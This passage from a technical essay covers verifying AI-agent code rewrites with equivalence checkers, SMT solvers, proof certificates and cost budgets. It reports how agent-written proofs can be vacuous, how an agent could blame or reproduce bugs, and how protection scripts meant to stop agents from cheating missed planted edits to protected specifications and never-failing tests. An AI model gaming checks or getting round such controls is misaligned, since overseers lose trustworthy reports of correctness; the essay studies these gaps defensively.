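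Dasu and colleagues found nine such bugs, one of them in a separate analysis of a program outside the 115. Several programs exposed leftover kernel memory to other software. Others cut names short, confused the codes for passing and dropping a network packet, or assigned a value where they should have compared two. The kernel's verifier had accepted all of them. Developers have fixed eight, and the ninth is in a project that has been inactive since 2021. Dasu and colleagues corrected the C code before running the other models on the 51 programs, so that those models' translations would not have to match buggy originals.

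The sorting is Heimdall's weak point, because a model does it. In the version that produced the 109 proofs, the agent that wrote the translation also judges the counterexamples to it. If the agent blames the C program for its own error, the process stops and the evidence goes to a developer, who may believe a plausible but wrong explanation. If it mistakes an old bug in the C program for a translation error, it may rewrite the Rust code to reproduce the bug. The proof then succeeds without anyone learning about the bug.

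To measure this, Dasu and colleagues ran Heimdall on 34 programs, 16 of which contained a planted bug. It reported 13 of the 16 bugs and raised no false alarms on the 18 correct programs. All eight of its reports in the main experiment were also genuine. It missed the other three planted bugs because the translations behaved the same as the faulty originals, so there were no differences to sort. In one of these cases, the agent had copied a leak of private data into Rust.

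These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Zero false alarms in 18 programs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The trial also scored only Heimdall's final outcome, so it does not show how often the model sorted individual counterexamples correctly.

A team working on safety-critical code can rely less on the model's judgment by keeping every counterexample, including those that led to a routine repair, and having a person review them. It can also require the model to give reasons that someone else can verify. For example, some of Heimdall's safety rules apply regardless of a program's purpose, such as the rule that a program must initialize all the data it sends out, and it is easy to confirm that the old code breaks one of these. Only someone responsible for the system should settle claims about what the old code's author intended, which are harder to confirm.

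### When no proof is available

The equivalence of some changes will stay unknown, and passing tests is weaker evidence for accepting them than a proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that attaches formal specifications to real software issues, reports that around a quarter of patches that pass every hidden test are still flawed. Fuzzing has the limits described earlier, and some tools define success in a way that obscures them. The C-to-Rust system in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) returns the fuzzer's counterexamples to the model, much as Heimdall does, but counts a translation as successful if the fuzzer finds none before time runs out.

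*Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (Wang and Xie, 2024) was an early proposal to let a model predict the verdict when a checker cannot reach one. The method runs Alive2 first, then passes any transformation that Alive2 cannot settle to a model trained on Alive2's past verdicts. A fuzzer then looks for counterexamples to some of the transformations that the model calls wrong. The best model, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, was right on up to 88% of a balanced set of 80 transformations. On hardware designs from Intel, the method found a real difference in a module that Alive2 could not process.

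For safety purposes, the fuzzer was applied to the wrong changes. It tested those that the model had flagged as suspect, while those that the model labelled correct received no further check. Suppose that one change in fourteen is wrong, as in Dristi and Dwyer's counts for refactorings that passed their tests, and that the model errs 12% of the time on both right and wrong changes. About one in a hundred of the changes it approves would still be wrong. That is better than one in fourteen but far from a proof, and the changes that Alive2 cannot decide may also be harder than average for the model.

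*MatchFixAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2025) uses agents for the whole task. A model compares six aspects of a function and its translation, including control flow, library calls and error handling. An agent then writes and runs tests based on this comparison and attempts a repair if it finds a difference, and another agent gives the verdict. In one case, a Go function counted the characters in a string, while its Rust translation counted bytes. An earlier tool had accepted the translation because the project's tests used only plain English letters. MatchFixAgent exposed the error by writing a test with an emoji, which takes four bytes.

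MatchFixAgent gave a verdict on 99.2% of 2,219 translation pairs from 24 projects, at an average of $1.22 and about five minutes each. Its verdict matched that of earlier validation methods in 72.8% of the cases where both gave one. Ibrahimzada and colleagues examined 145 of the disagreements by hand and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7%. On the hardest set, human-written translations into Rust, it was right in only 12.5%. It also repaired 134 of 265 faulty translations, compared with 49 for earlier methods, although a repair counted as successful if the project's failing tests then passed.

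Unlike a proof tool, MatchFixAgent nearly always gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is a reason for caution. The most common cause of its wrong verdicts was the model making something up. If the control-flow graphs of the two functions are at least 70% similar, MatchFixAgent also records their control flow as equivalent without querying the model, even though replacing `<` with `<=` can leave the graph unchanged. Ibrahimzada and colleagues did not check the verdicts on which both methods agreed, and acknowledge that they have no measure of MatchFixAgent's true accuracy.

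Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, used a benchmark called CETBench to test more directly how well models judge equivalence. In the part of the benchmark most like an agent's rewrite, they took two identical copies of a Python program and made one to five small edits. Some sets of edits were harmless, such as negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches. Others broke the program, such as negating the condition without swapping the branches.

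| Model | Broken programs detected | Harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 90.5% |

Newer models are clearly better, and those of late 2026 probably exceed GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 still missed 7% of broken programs that were a few edits away from the original, and accepted only 55% of equivalent pairs of programs that two people had written separately. Models' explanations are also unreliable, because they often gave the right answer for a wrong reason. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering reduced its detection rate from 81% to 65.5%.

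In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether two patches would give the same test results, without running them. Requiring a more structured argument, in which the model stated its premises and traced each test, raised its accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78% to 89%. In one pair, the model had assumed that `format()` was Python's built-in function, but tracing the call showed that the project defined its own. Even with this structure, the model accepted as equivalent about 17% of the pairs that differed. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) checks an agent's argument formally. It replaces library functions with placeholders, so an argument fails if it merely assumes that two differently named functions behave alike.

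A model's judgment is most useful when it leads to something a program can run. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in the software that controls an agent. The agent proposes evidence, but ordinary code determines how much each piece counts. If the agent claims to have reproduced a fault, the claim counts only as a reference to the source code until the software itself has run the input and detected the fault. Of 475 suspected null-pointer errors, this method confirmed 293, while a similar agent without it confirmed 253. A team can apply the same rule to unknown verdicts. A counterexample that runs is enough to reject a change, whoever found it, but a model's opinion that two versions are equivalent leaves the verdict at *unknown*.

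## What a passed check does not cover

A team can follow every step so far, obtain a verdict of *proved* and still install a change that fails in service. The comparison may have left out the behaviour that goes wrong, the proved statement may be weaker than the team realized, or one of the tools may have produced a wrong result.

### Loops, hardware and interrupts

Suppose an agent narrows a loop counter from 32 bits to 16 to save memory. The two versions agree for up to 65,535 readings. If the function receives 70,000, the new counter wraps around to 0 before reaching the end, and the loop never stops. A check limited to a few dozen iterations, as Alive2's usually are, passes this change. Ruling out the error requires a proof by induction, or a limit on the number of readings that a tool such as CBMC can confirm.

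Other gaps come from features that the checker does not support. Berger and colleagues began work on arm-tv after one of them heard from a software architect at a large car manufacturer who wanted to use the newest version of LLVM. Safety-critical projects usually keep one compiler for a product's life, because engineers know its faults and how to avoid them. The researchers wanted a push-button tool that could show whether a compiler upgrade had broken such software, but they write that they have not fully achieved this. arm-tv still does not support volatile memory, interrupt handlers, inline assembly or concurrency, all common in embedded software. A team can move code that uses these features into small functions that the agent may not edit, and check the rest.

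A tool that accepts such code but models it too simply is more dangerous than one that rejects it. On many devices, reading a status register also clears it. Suppose an old routine reads the register twice, first to discard stale flags and then to get the current ones. An agent deletes the first read as redundant. If the checker treats the register as ordinary memory, both reads return the same value and the change passes. On the device, the new routine reacts to a fault that has already cleared. To prevent this, the checker should count every access to a hardware register as an observable event, as R2C2 does with file operations.

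Interrupts cause a similar problem:

```c
int v = speed;                          // old: one read
if (v < LIMIT) set_motor(v);

if (speed < LIMIT) set_motor(speed);    // new: two reads
```

The old and new code are equivalent if nothing else runs between the two reads. But if an interrupt handler updates `speed` between them, the new code tests one value and sends another, which may be above the limit. A checker can expose the difference by treating each read of a shared variable as a new, unknown value, but it will then also reject some harmless changes. Berger and colleagues do not plan to make arm-tv reason about several threads at once, but they think it could detect a compiler illegally moving a read or write past a synchronization instruction.

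Assumptions about called functions can be wrong too, and one such assumption caused most of Alive2's misses on known LLVM bugs. A team can write each assumption as a contract and check the called function against it.

### Rounding, time and stack

Floating-point proofs usually assume that the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. An agent can then safely replace `-(a * b)` with `(-a) * b`, because this rounding treats positive and negative numbers alike. If a library has switched the processor to rounding upwards, the two expressions can differ in the last digit. arm-tv supports only the default mode, which is rounding to nearest. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes checkers that report any other mode as "not certified". A proof holds only in the rounding mode it assumes, so the team should look for code that changes the mode.

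Running time and stack use, which most checks leave out, can also change. Suppose an agent replaces merge sort with a simple version of quicksort, which is often faster. Both produce the same sorted list of integers, so the check passes. For 1,000 numbers, merge sort needs at most about 10,000 comparisons, but quicksort can need almost 500,000 if the numbers are in an unfavourable order. Its calls can also nest nearly 1,000 deep, compared with about 10 for merge sort. A controller with a fixed deadline and a small stack could miss the deadline or overflow the stack. Repeating the analysis of worst-case time and stack use on the compiled program after each accepted change would catch these problems, and certifiers may require it anyway.

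### The correctness-security gap

A change can preserve everything a program computes and still make it less secure. D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, give an example much like this one:

```c
void crypt(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    /* ... use the key ... */
    key = 0;                  // wipe the key
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so the assignment has no effect on any result. GCC removes such assignments whenever optimization is on, and researchers have formally proved that the removal is correct. An agent asked to delete redundant code might do the same. The equivalence check passes because it does not treat local variables as observable, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker could find it through a memory dump or a bug elsewhere in the program.

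D'Silva and colleagues show that several other standard optimizations can have such effects. Copying a function's body into its caller can keep a password in memory for as long as the caller runs. Reordering instructions can load a secret before the program has checked whether it is running with the right privileges. Simplifying one branch of an `if` statement can reveal which branch the program took, even if the developer deliberately gave both branches the same amount of work.

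They trace the gap to correctness proofs that describe the program's state but not the machine's. Whether two programs are equivalent depends on what an observer can see. In their example, one program sets `x` to 5 and `y` to `x + 1`, and another sets `x` to 3 and `y` to `x + 3`. Both end with `y` equal to 6, so only an observer who can see `x` can tell them apart. A team can therefore narrow the gap by also comparing whatever an attacker might see, such as what a function leaves in memory. It can also wipe secrets with a library function designed to survive optimization, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`, and forbid the agent from removing the call.

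Timing is harder to protect. Cryptographers write *constant-time* code, in which the branches taken and memory addresses used do not depend on a secret. *Breaking Bad* (2024) examined compiled cryptographic libraries and found that compilers had undone this protection on every processor architecture, compiler version and optimization level tested. Checking the agent's source code is therefore not enough to show that the compiled code is constant-time.

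*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes a stronger remedy. In Kyber and HQC, two encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, compilers had turned division by a constant into instructions whose running time depended on the number being divided. The method treats both numbers in a division as visible to the attacker, so the proof fails for a program that divides a secret. A theorem about the compiler extends the guarantee to the assembly code.

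Xu, Lu and colleagues note in *Silent Bugs Matter* that people often dispute who is responsible for such bugs. Compiler developers expect programmers to know every rule of the language, while programmers may wrongly assume their code is secure. An agent cannot reliably tell which apparently useless lines are security measures, so the team has to mark those lines before the agent starts.

### Old faults and undefined behaviour

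New code that is proved equivalent to the old code also has the old code's faults, as when Heimdall's agent reproduced a leak of private data. Some faults, such as reading past the end of an array or using uninitialized data, are errors in any program, so the team can check the new code for them with CBMC or a similar tool without a full specification.

Undefined behaviour creates the opposite problem, because a refinement check can let useful old behaviour disappear. Suppose a controller counts milliseconds in a signed 32-bit integer, which overflows after about 25 days:

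```c
int next = ms + 1;
if (next < ms) restart_clock();
```

The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, but in the installed program the number wraps around to a negative value and the clock restarts as intended. An agent following the standard may delete the second line, since `next` can be less than `ms` only after an overflow. A refinement check passes the change because it allows the new code to do anything once the old code has overflowed. After 25 days, the updated controller keeps running with a negative time.

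Such deletions have caused real vulnerabilities. D'Silva and colleagues cite CVE-2009-1897, a Linux kernel flaw in which the code used a pointer before testing whether it was null. Using a null pointer is undefined behavior, so the compiler treated the test as unnecessary and removed it.

The safest remedy is to compare the new program with the binary already in service, because processors define the result in many cases where C does not. Berger and colleagues note that ARM's signed division instruction returns 0 when the divisor is 0. If the old binary depends on that result, comparing the binaries will show whether the new one still produces it. An easier option is to compile the old code for the check with a setting that makes signed overflow wrap around, such as `-fwrapv` in GCC and Clang. The team can also prove that the old code never triggers undefined behaviour on allowed inputs,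 so refinement no longer permits anything unexpected.

A precondition can also become false after the check. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up soon after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a measure of horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion overflowed. An equivalence check would have passed this software, since the relevant code had not changed. A team can reduce the risk by having the program test important preconditions as it runs and respond safely when one fails.

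### Proofs that establish nothing

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test that asked an AI model to formalize a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The model wrote a theorem in which *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem has a valid proof even though the original claim is false.

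Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize a software package and received 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. In a response, Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the hard part is now the specification and the model of the code. If an AI writes a formal description of a program, it may omit an error path, and every proof about that description will still pass. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement. It returned something close to the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the database.

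The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the examples support it. Equivalence checking avoids part of the problem, because the old code serves as the specification and an ordinary program translates both versions into formulas. People still have to choose the preconditions and observables, and they can get these wrong in the same ways. When an AI writes the model, Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing of the model against the program, which catches some errors with little effort.

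*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measures how little an accepted proof can establish. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which an `ensures` clause states what a function guarantees about its result. They reproduced an earlier method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a language model writes a Dafny program and the system then translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks.

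| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with an `ensures` clause that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny proves that a program without an `ensures` clause terminates and never reads outside an array, but it proves nothing about whether the answer is right. The example in the prompt had no `ensures` clause either. It listed some expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Of the attempts at HumanEval, 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs contributed little to that.

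Vempaty and colleagues emphasize the last row of the table, which they describe as a roughly fortyfold gap. That row comes from a simple scan for names defined in the specification. The scan rejects a useful guarantee when it is written directly in the clause, and accepts a named condition even when it is always true. The third row is therefore better evidence, and there, about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs still guaranteed nothing about their results.

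Requiring a guarantee helps only if the guarantee is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification, and used it to generate Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of the 1,080 programs in which every component passed still failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 did. They illustrate one possible cause with a function that should return the largest number in a list but guarantees only that the result is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, it can return 0 and pass. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as errors in translation or in the tests.

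An equivalence check has the same weakness if it compares too little, for instance only the return value of a function that writes its result to memory. Several simple tests can expose an empty proof:

- Replace the conclusion with an unrelated one and run the proof again. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that does this. If the proof still passes, its assumptions probably contradict one another. The idea came from a theorem about special functions that a review by back-translation had judged faithful, although two of its assumptions could not both be true.
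- Search for known tricks. The script in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) looks for five, including a theorem about an empty set of cases and an operation that always returns the same acceptable constant.
- Test the guarantee itself by giving it wrong outputs, which it should reject.

### When the solver is wrong

A solver has a *soundness bug* if it can give a wrong answer. In an equivalence check, a wrong "satisfiable" produces a false counterexample, which the team discovers when it runs both programs on that input. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is much worse, because it produces a false proof of equivalence and the team has no counterexample to test.

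Fuzzers keep finding bugs in mature solvers. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, report 39 new bugs of all kinds in Z3 and cvc5 from a six-month campaign. In one case, Z3 reported finding two integers whose product would have to be about 6.95. *Once4All* (2025) describes another fuzzer that found four soundness bugs in the same two solvers. Three of the Z3 bugs it found, not necessarily soundness bugs, had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

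Philipp found examples of the more dangerous error, in which a solver declares a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Z3 reported that no subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} containing 0 has four elements when combined with itself, although the whole set does. Checks of C code do not need Z3's theory of sets, but they do need bit vectors, and two bit-vector solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, made the same error. Both incorrectly applied the rule for naming several parts of a formula at once.

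Running a second solver is the simplest protection against solver bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) used disagreements between solvers to find soundness bugs in Z3 and in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The second solver should have a separate origin. A team that compared only Boolector and its successor, Bitwuzla, would have missed the error they shared.

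A *proof certificate* gives stronger protection. The solver records the steps behind its answer, and a much simpler program checks them. Suppose a solver claims that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate needs only two steps. The first is that *x* must be true, with a citation to conditions 1 and 2. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step is a contradiction, with citations to the first step and conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only follows the citations, without searching, so it can be small enough to prove correct.

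Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend Z3 to produce certificates and write checkers with machine-checked proofs of soundness. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. Certifying them and checking how the verifier had produced the solver's questions took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the verification. The packages were the project's own, and only 16 of the answers concerned bit vectors, which went through a separate checker. The system also certified the answers to 80 of a further 81 bit-vector questions, and the remaining question was satisfiable.

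*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that rebuilds proofs from the solver cvc5 inside Lean, where the kernel checks them. The tool handles only around 200 of cvc5's 662 proof rules.

Certificate checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found that one widely used checker accepted a final step with no supporting citations, so it could verify a contradiction that did not exist. Another read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Even a correct checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong problem. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it proved a contradiction in a different problem from the one it was given, and Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof. The checker therefore has to read the original problem itself and confirm that the certificate applies to it.

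### Instructions and later compilation

Before a solver can compare machine code, someone has to describe what each instruction does. Berger and colleagues wrote descriptions of about 1,400 ARM instructions by hand, in 8,100 lines of code, and testing revealed many bugs in them. They also built a version that derives the descriptions from ARM's own machine-readable specification. That version had only a few bugs, in places where they still had to connect it to the specification by hand.

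A checker and a compiler can share a mistake. In one case, two parts of LLVM extended a one-bit function argument to 32 bits in different ways, and arm-tv matched the part that LLVM's developers later decided was wrong. Berger and colleagues found the conflict because they also ran arm-tv on the other part. They use the manufacturer's specification and have written more than 7,500 tests for arm-tv, but they still worry that it may miss violations of the rules for how functions pass data to one another.

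A proof about LLVM IR also does not cover the compilation that follows. For example, arm-tv found a bug in how LLVM compiled a function that sets one bit of a number and then applies a fixed mask to the result. LLVM dropped the mask, so for an input of 1, the compiled function returned 1 instead of 0. An equivalence proof about the LLVM IR would have been valid, but the device would still have computed the wrong number.

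The remedy is to check the binary, either by using a tool such as arm-tv after the source-level check or by comparing the old and new binaries directly. This works best for small functions. On a set of larger, more realistic programs, 40% of arm-tv's checks timed out, even after Berger and colleagues improved its handling of memory. arm-tv also uses LLVM's optimizer to simplify the code before comparing it, so the optimizer must also be trusted. A verified compiler such as CompCert covers most of the remaining translation, with some loss of speed.

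### Planting known faults

A team can estimate how much its check misses by running it on deliberately wrong changes. The team might replace `<` with `<=`, swap two arguments, remove a valve command or delete a memory wipe. The check should refute every one. If a planted fault passes, either the edit was harmless or the team has found a gap in the check.

Heimdall caught all 119 faulty edits, but by the rule used earlier for error rates, it could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar faults. The estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of fault, so the team should plant faults for every gap it believes it has closed, including a missing hardware read and a loop that goes wrong only after many iterations.

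Philipp applied the idea to the verified code in the checkers and other packages. Verification rejected 396 of the 492 altered versions that compiled, or 80.5%. Many of the other 96 were harmless, but some changes to the code that prints the verdict were not. The proofs did not cover that code, so six edits written to make the checkers print a wrong verdict all passed. After Philipp's agents extended the proofs, verification rejected all 23 alterations of this kind.

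Philipp then planted faults in the whole process, including the scripts meant to stop agents from cheating:

| Planted fault | Number | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation into solver questions | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| False verdict from the printing code | 3 | 3 |

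The checkers caught every fault planted to test them, but the scripts around them missed most of the faults they should have stopped. For example, the scripts kept an agent from changing a protected specification with its editing tools but not with a common shell command. Philipp fixed all of these gaps, and a second run stopped every planted fault. However, that run used the same faults, and the scripts still operate under the agents' own account, so an agent that wrote to a protected file through Python could also change the record that protects it.

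Planted faults test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. Separate AI agents found the most serious gap in Philipp's system while reviewing the formal description of the verifier's internal language. In the fourth review, they built a file that two trusted programs read differently, and the system reported a false proof as both validated and certified. The original agents' tests had passed every time. Philipp kept the file as a permanent test and now compares how the two programs read millions of generated inputs.

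## What checking costs across many changes

A solver can finish checking one function in half a second and still be working on another after ten minutes. A team that checks one change a week can wait, but a team whose agents change hundreds of functions a day has to estimate how many checks will never finish and how much work it will take to check those changes another way.

### What makes a query slow

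Pointers cause much of the difficulty. Two pointers either hold the same address or they don't, which gives two cases. Three pointers can match or differ in five ways, five pointers in 52, and ten in 115,975. A solver's proof has to cover all of these cases, though the solver doesn't try them one at a time. Writes that partly overlap add more cases.

Multiplication takes a lot of computation to check because it needs a large circuit. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 one-bit adders. The simplest circuit for multiplying them combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which makes 1,024 pairs, and then adds up the results. 64-bit numbers make 4,096 pairs, and 12-bit numbers make only 144. Multiplying by a fixed power of two takes almost no computation to check, because it only shifts the bits.

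Long functions are harder to check than short ones, because later values depend on earlier ones and each branch adds conditions. Checking is much easier if the two versions still share most of their code, because identical calculations on identical inputs need no further reasoning.

### How arm-tv checks compiled code

The best measurements of these costs come from arm-tv, the tool that Berger and colleagues built to check LLVM's ARM machine code against the original LLVM IR. To make the two comparable, arm-tv translates the machine code back into LLVM IR, a step known as *lifting*:

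1. LLVM compiles the function to ARM code.
2. The lifter replaces each ARM instruction with LLVM IR that has the same effect on a simulated set of registers and a small stack.
3. LLVM's optimizer removes whatever the function doesn't need.
4. Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function.

In one of their examples, the ARM code for dividing one 64-bit number by another has two instructions, a division and a return. Lifting turns them into 313 instructions, mostly to set up the simulated processor, and the optimizer cuts these to ten. Several of the ten test for special cases such as a zero divisor, for which ARM defines a result and LLVM IR does not. The simulated registers start with arbitrary values, so compiled code that relies on a register's leftover value fails the check.

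Checking pointers took much more computation in this setting. In LLVM IR, a pointer belongs to a particular block of memory, and Alive2 can record a position in a 30-byte block with five bits. In machine code, a pointer is a 64-bit number that may point anywhere in memory. At first, Alive2 sometimes failed on lifted functions with only two memory operations.

Berger and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by copying facts from the original function to the lifted one. If the original reads and writes only whole 32-bit words at addresses divisible by four, the solver can treat memory as a row of words instead of single bytes, which shrinks the formula to about a quarter of its size. If the original's behavior would be undefined unless a pointer refers to valid memory, the solver can assume the pointer is valid in the machine code too. In many cases these measures made the memory part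 of the formula about ten times smaller.

They then ran arm-tv on functions from LLVM's unit tests and from the C and C++ programs in SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection for measuring computer performance. They limited the check of each function to 10 minutes of processor time and 4 GB of memory.

| | LLVM unit tests | SPEC CPU 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 232,981 | 87,738 |
| Timeouts before the memory improvements | 7.0% | 43% |
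| Timeouts after | 3.1% | 40% |

The SPEC functions are generally larger, but they also timed out more often than unit tests of similar size. Berger and colleagues attribute this to heavy use of pointers, including pointers to functions and to other pointers. If the 40% applies to every SPEC function, the timeouts alone used about 5,800 hours of processor time, or nearly four days on the 64-thread test machine.

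Those timeouts did little harm to the search for compiler bugs. arm-tv found 45 bugs, 39 of which LLVM's developers have fixed. Most were found by checking code that fuzzers had generated, a few by checking LLVM's own tests, and none by checking the SPEC functions. Someone hunting for bugs can skip a function that times out and try another, but a safety team needs an answer about the function it intends to install.

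The 40% is only a rough guide to changes made by agents, because arm-tv compares a function with its compiled form. If a team gives Alive2 the old and new versions as LLVM IR, pointers keep their blocks and the queries are usually easier. A team could check every change this way and save the slower comparison of binaries for versions it is about to install.

### Unsupported code is a separate cost

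arm-tv counts unsupported features separately from timeouts, and a budget should do the same. More processor time may turn a timeout into a verdict, but it does nothing for an instruction that the tool can't model.

Of the SPEC functions that Berger and colleagues could not process, 47% contained instructions that Alive2 doesn't support, mostly for handling exceptions. Another 16% involved functions that take a variable number of arguments, such as C's `printf`. Of the unsupported unit tests, 55% passed vectors between functions in ways for which LLVM has no guaranteed stable convention. The two sets are not directly comparable because the researchers had already removed unit tests that Alive2 could not handle but kept every SPEC function that compiled to ARM code.

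A team should therefore check which features its own code uses. C has no exceptions, so a controller written in C avoids the largest SPEC group, but it may well contain volatile variables and interrupt handlers. The equivalence checker spends almost no processor time on an unsupported function, but a person then has to check it unless the team has another tool that can handle it.

### What AI-written proofs cost

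R2C2's proofs cost $2.91 and took 23.3 minutes on average, but most of the programs were very short. AI has written proofs about much larger programs, though most of those proofs were of a different kind.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

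The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed generated data to a library and watch for failures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they turned the expected outcomes into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library.

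The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

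The theorems have limits that would matter in a controller. They describe a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They cover only the chosen entry points. Claude also patched bugs, so some proofs apply to the repaired code and not to the version already in use.

Proving that code never crashes is also much weaker than proving equivalence. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, and two versions of a function could both be proved crash-free and still return different answers. However, the theorems also rule out failed assertions, so a team could write a test that runs the old and new code on the same input and asserts that the results match. Proving that this test never fails would establish equivalence for every input below the size limit, but the proof would have to cover two programs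 at once and would probably take more work.

Google DeepMind has proved more demanding properties for a single library, libsignal, the reference implementation of the messaging app Signal's protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies key security properties of the library's ARM machine code. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which nobody needs to read because Lean's kernel checks them. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction descriptions that nobody has proved correct, so people do need to read those. At 200 lines an hour, that would take 130 hours.

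Averages for successful proofs also leave out the attempts that fail. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes one such case, from a research project on Rust's rules for borrowing data. Most parts of the theorem were easy, but one took months. Four attempts with Claude used more than 3,000 compilation runs and cost about $3,000. A student then finished every remaining case in two days. A research theorem is a poor guide to ordinary rewrites, and newer models may do better. But $3,000 would pay for about a thousand proofs at R2C2's average, so each attempt needs a spending limit.

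### A budget for 500 functions a day

Suppose agents change 500 functions a day, and 40% of the checks time out after ten minutes. The 200 timeouts use 33 hours of processor time, which a 64-thread machine can finish in about half an hour. Churchill and colleagues paid roughly one cent per hour of processor time in 2019. At that price the timeouts would cost 33 cents a day, and at ten times that price, about $3.

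The team then sends the 200 functions to AI provers. At R2C2's averages, this adds $582 and 78 hours of agent time, or about four hours if 20 agents work in parallel. Suppose the provers settle 90% of the functions, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each of the others:

| Timeout rate | Functions that time out | Processor hours | AI proofs | Agent hours | Engineer hours | Engineer cost |
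|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 2.5 | $44 | 6 | 3 | $300 |
| 10% | 50 | 8 | $146 | 19 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 17 | $291 | 39 | 20 | $2,000 |
| 40% | 200 | 33 | $582 | 78 | 40 | $4,000 |

In general, the daily cost of unfinished checks is

N × t × (s + a + u × h × w)

where *N* is the number of changed functions and *t* the share that time out. For each timeout, the team pays *s* for processor time and *a* for an AI proof attempt. A share *u* of these functions then needs *h* hours from an engineer who costs *w* an hour. Every part of the cost is proportional to *t*, so halving the timeout rate halves the total.

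At these prices, engineers cost more than AI proofs once *u* exceeds 1.5%. If the provers fail on three of the 200 functions, reviewing those three costs more than all 200 attempts. The assumed success rate of 90% may be too high. R2C2 reached an answer on 512 of 519 short programs, but functions that a solver can't resolve are probably longer and harder, so each attempt would also cost more.

Unsupported functions can add even more review time. If another 5% of the 500 functions use features that neither the checker nor the AI prover supports, engineers spend 50 hours reviewing those 25 functions, more than they spend on the reviews caused by a 40% timeout rate.

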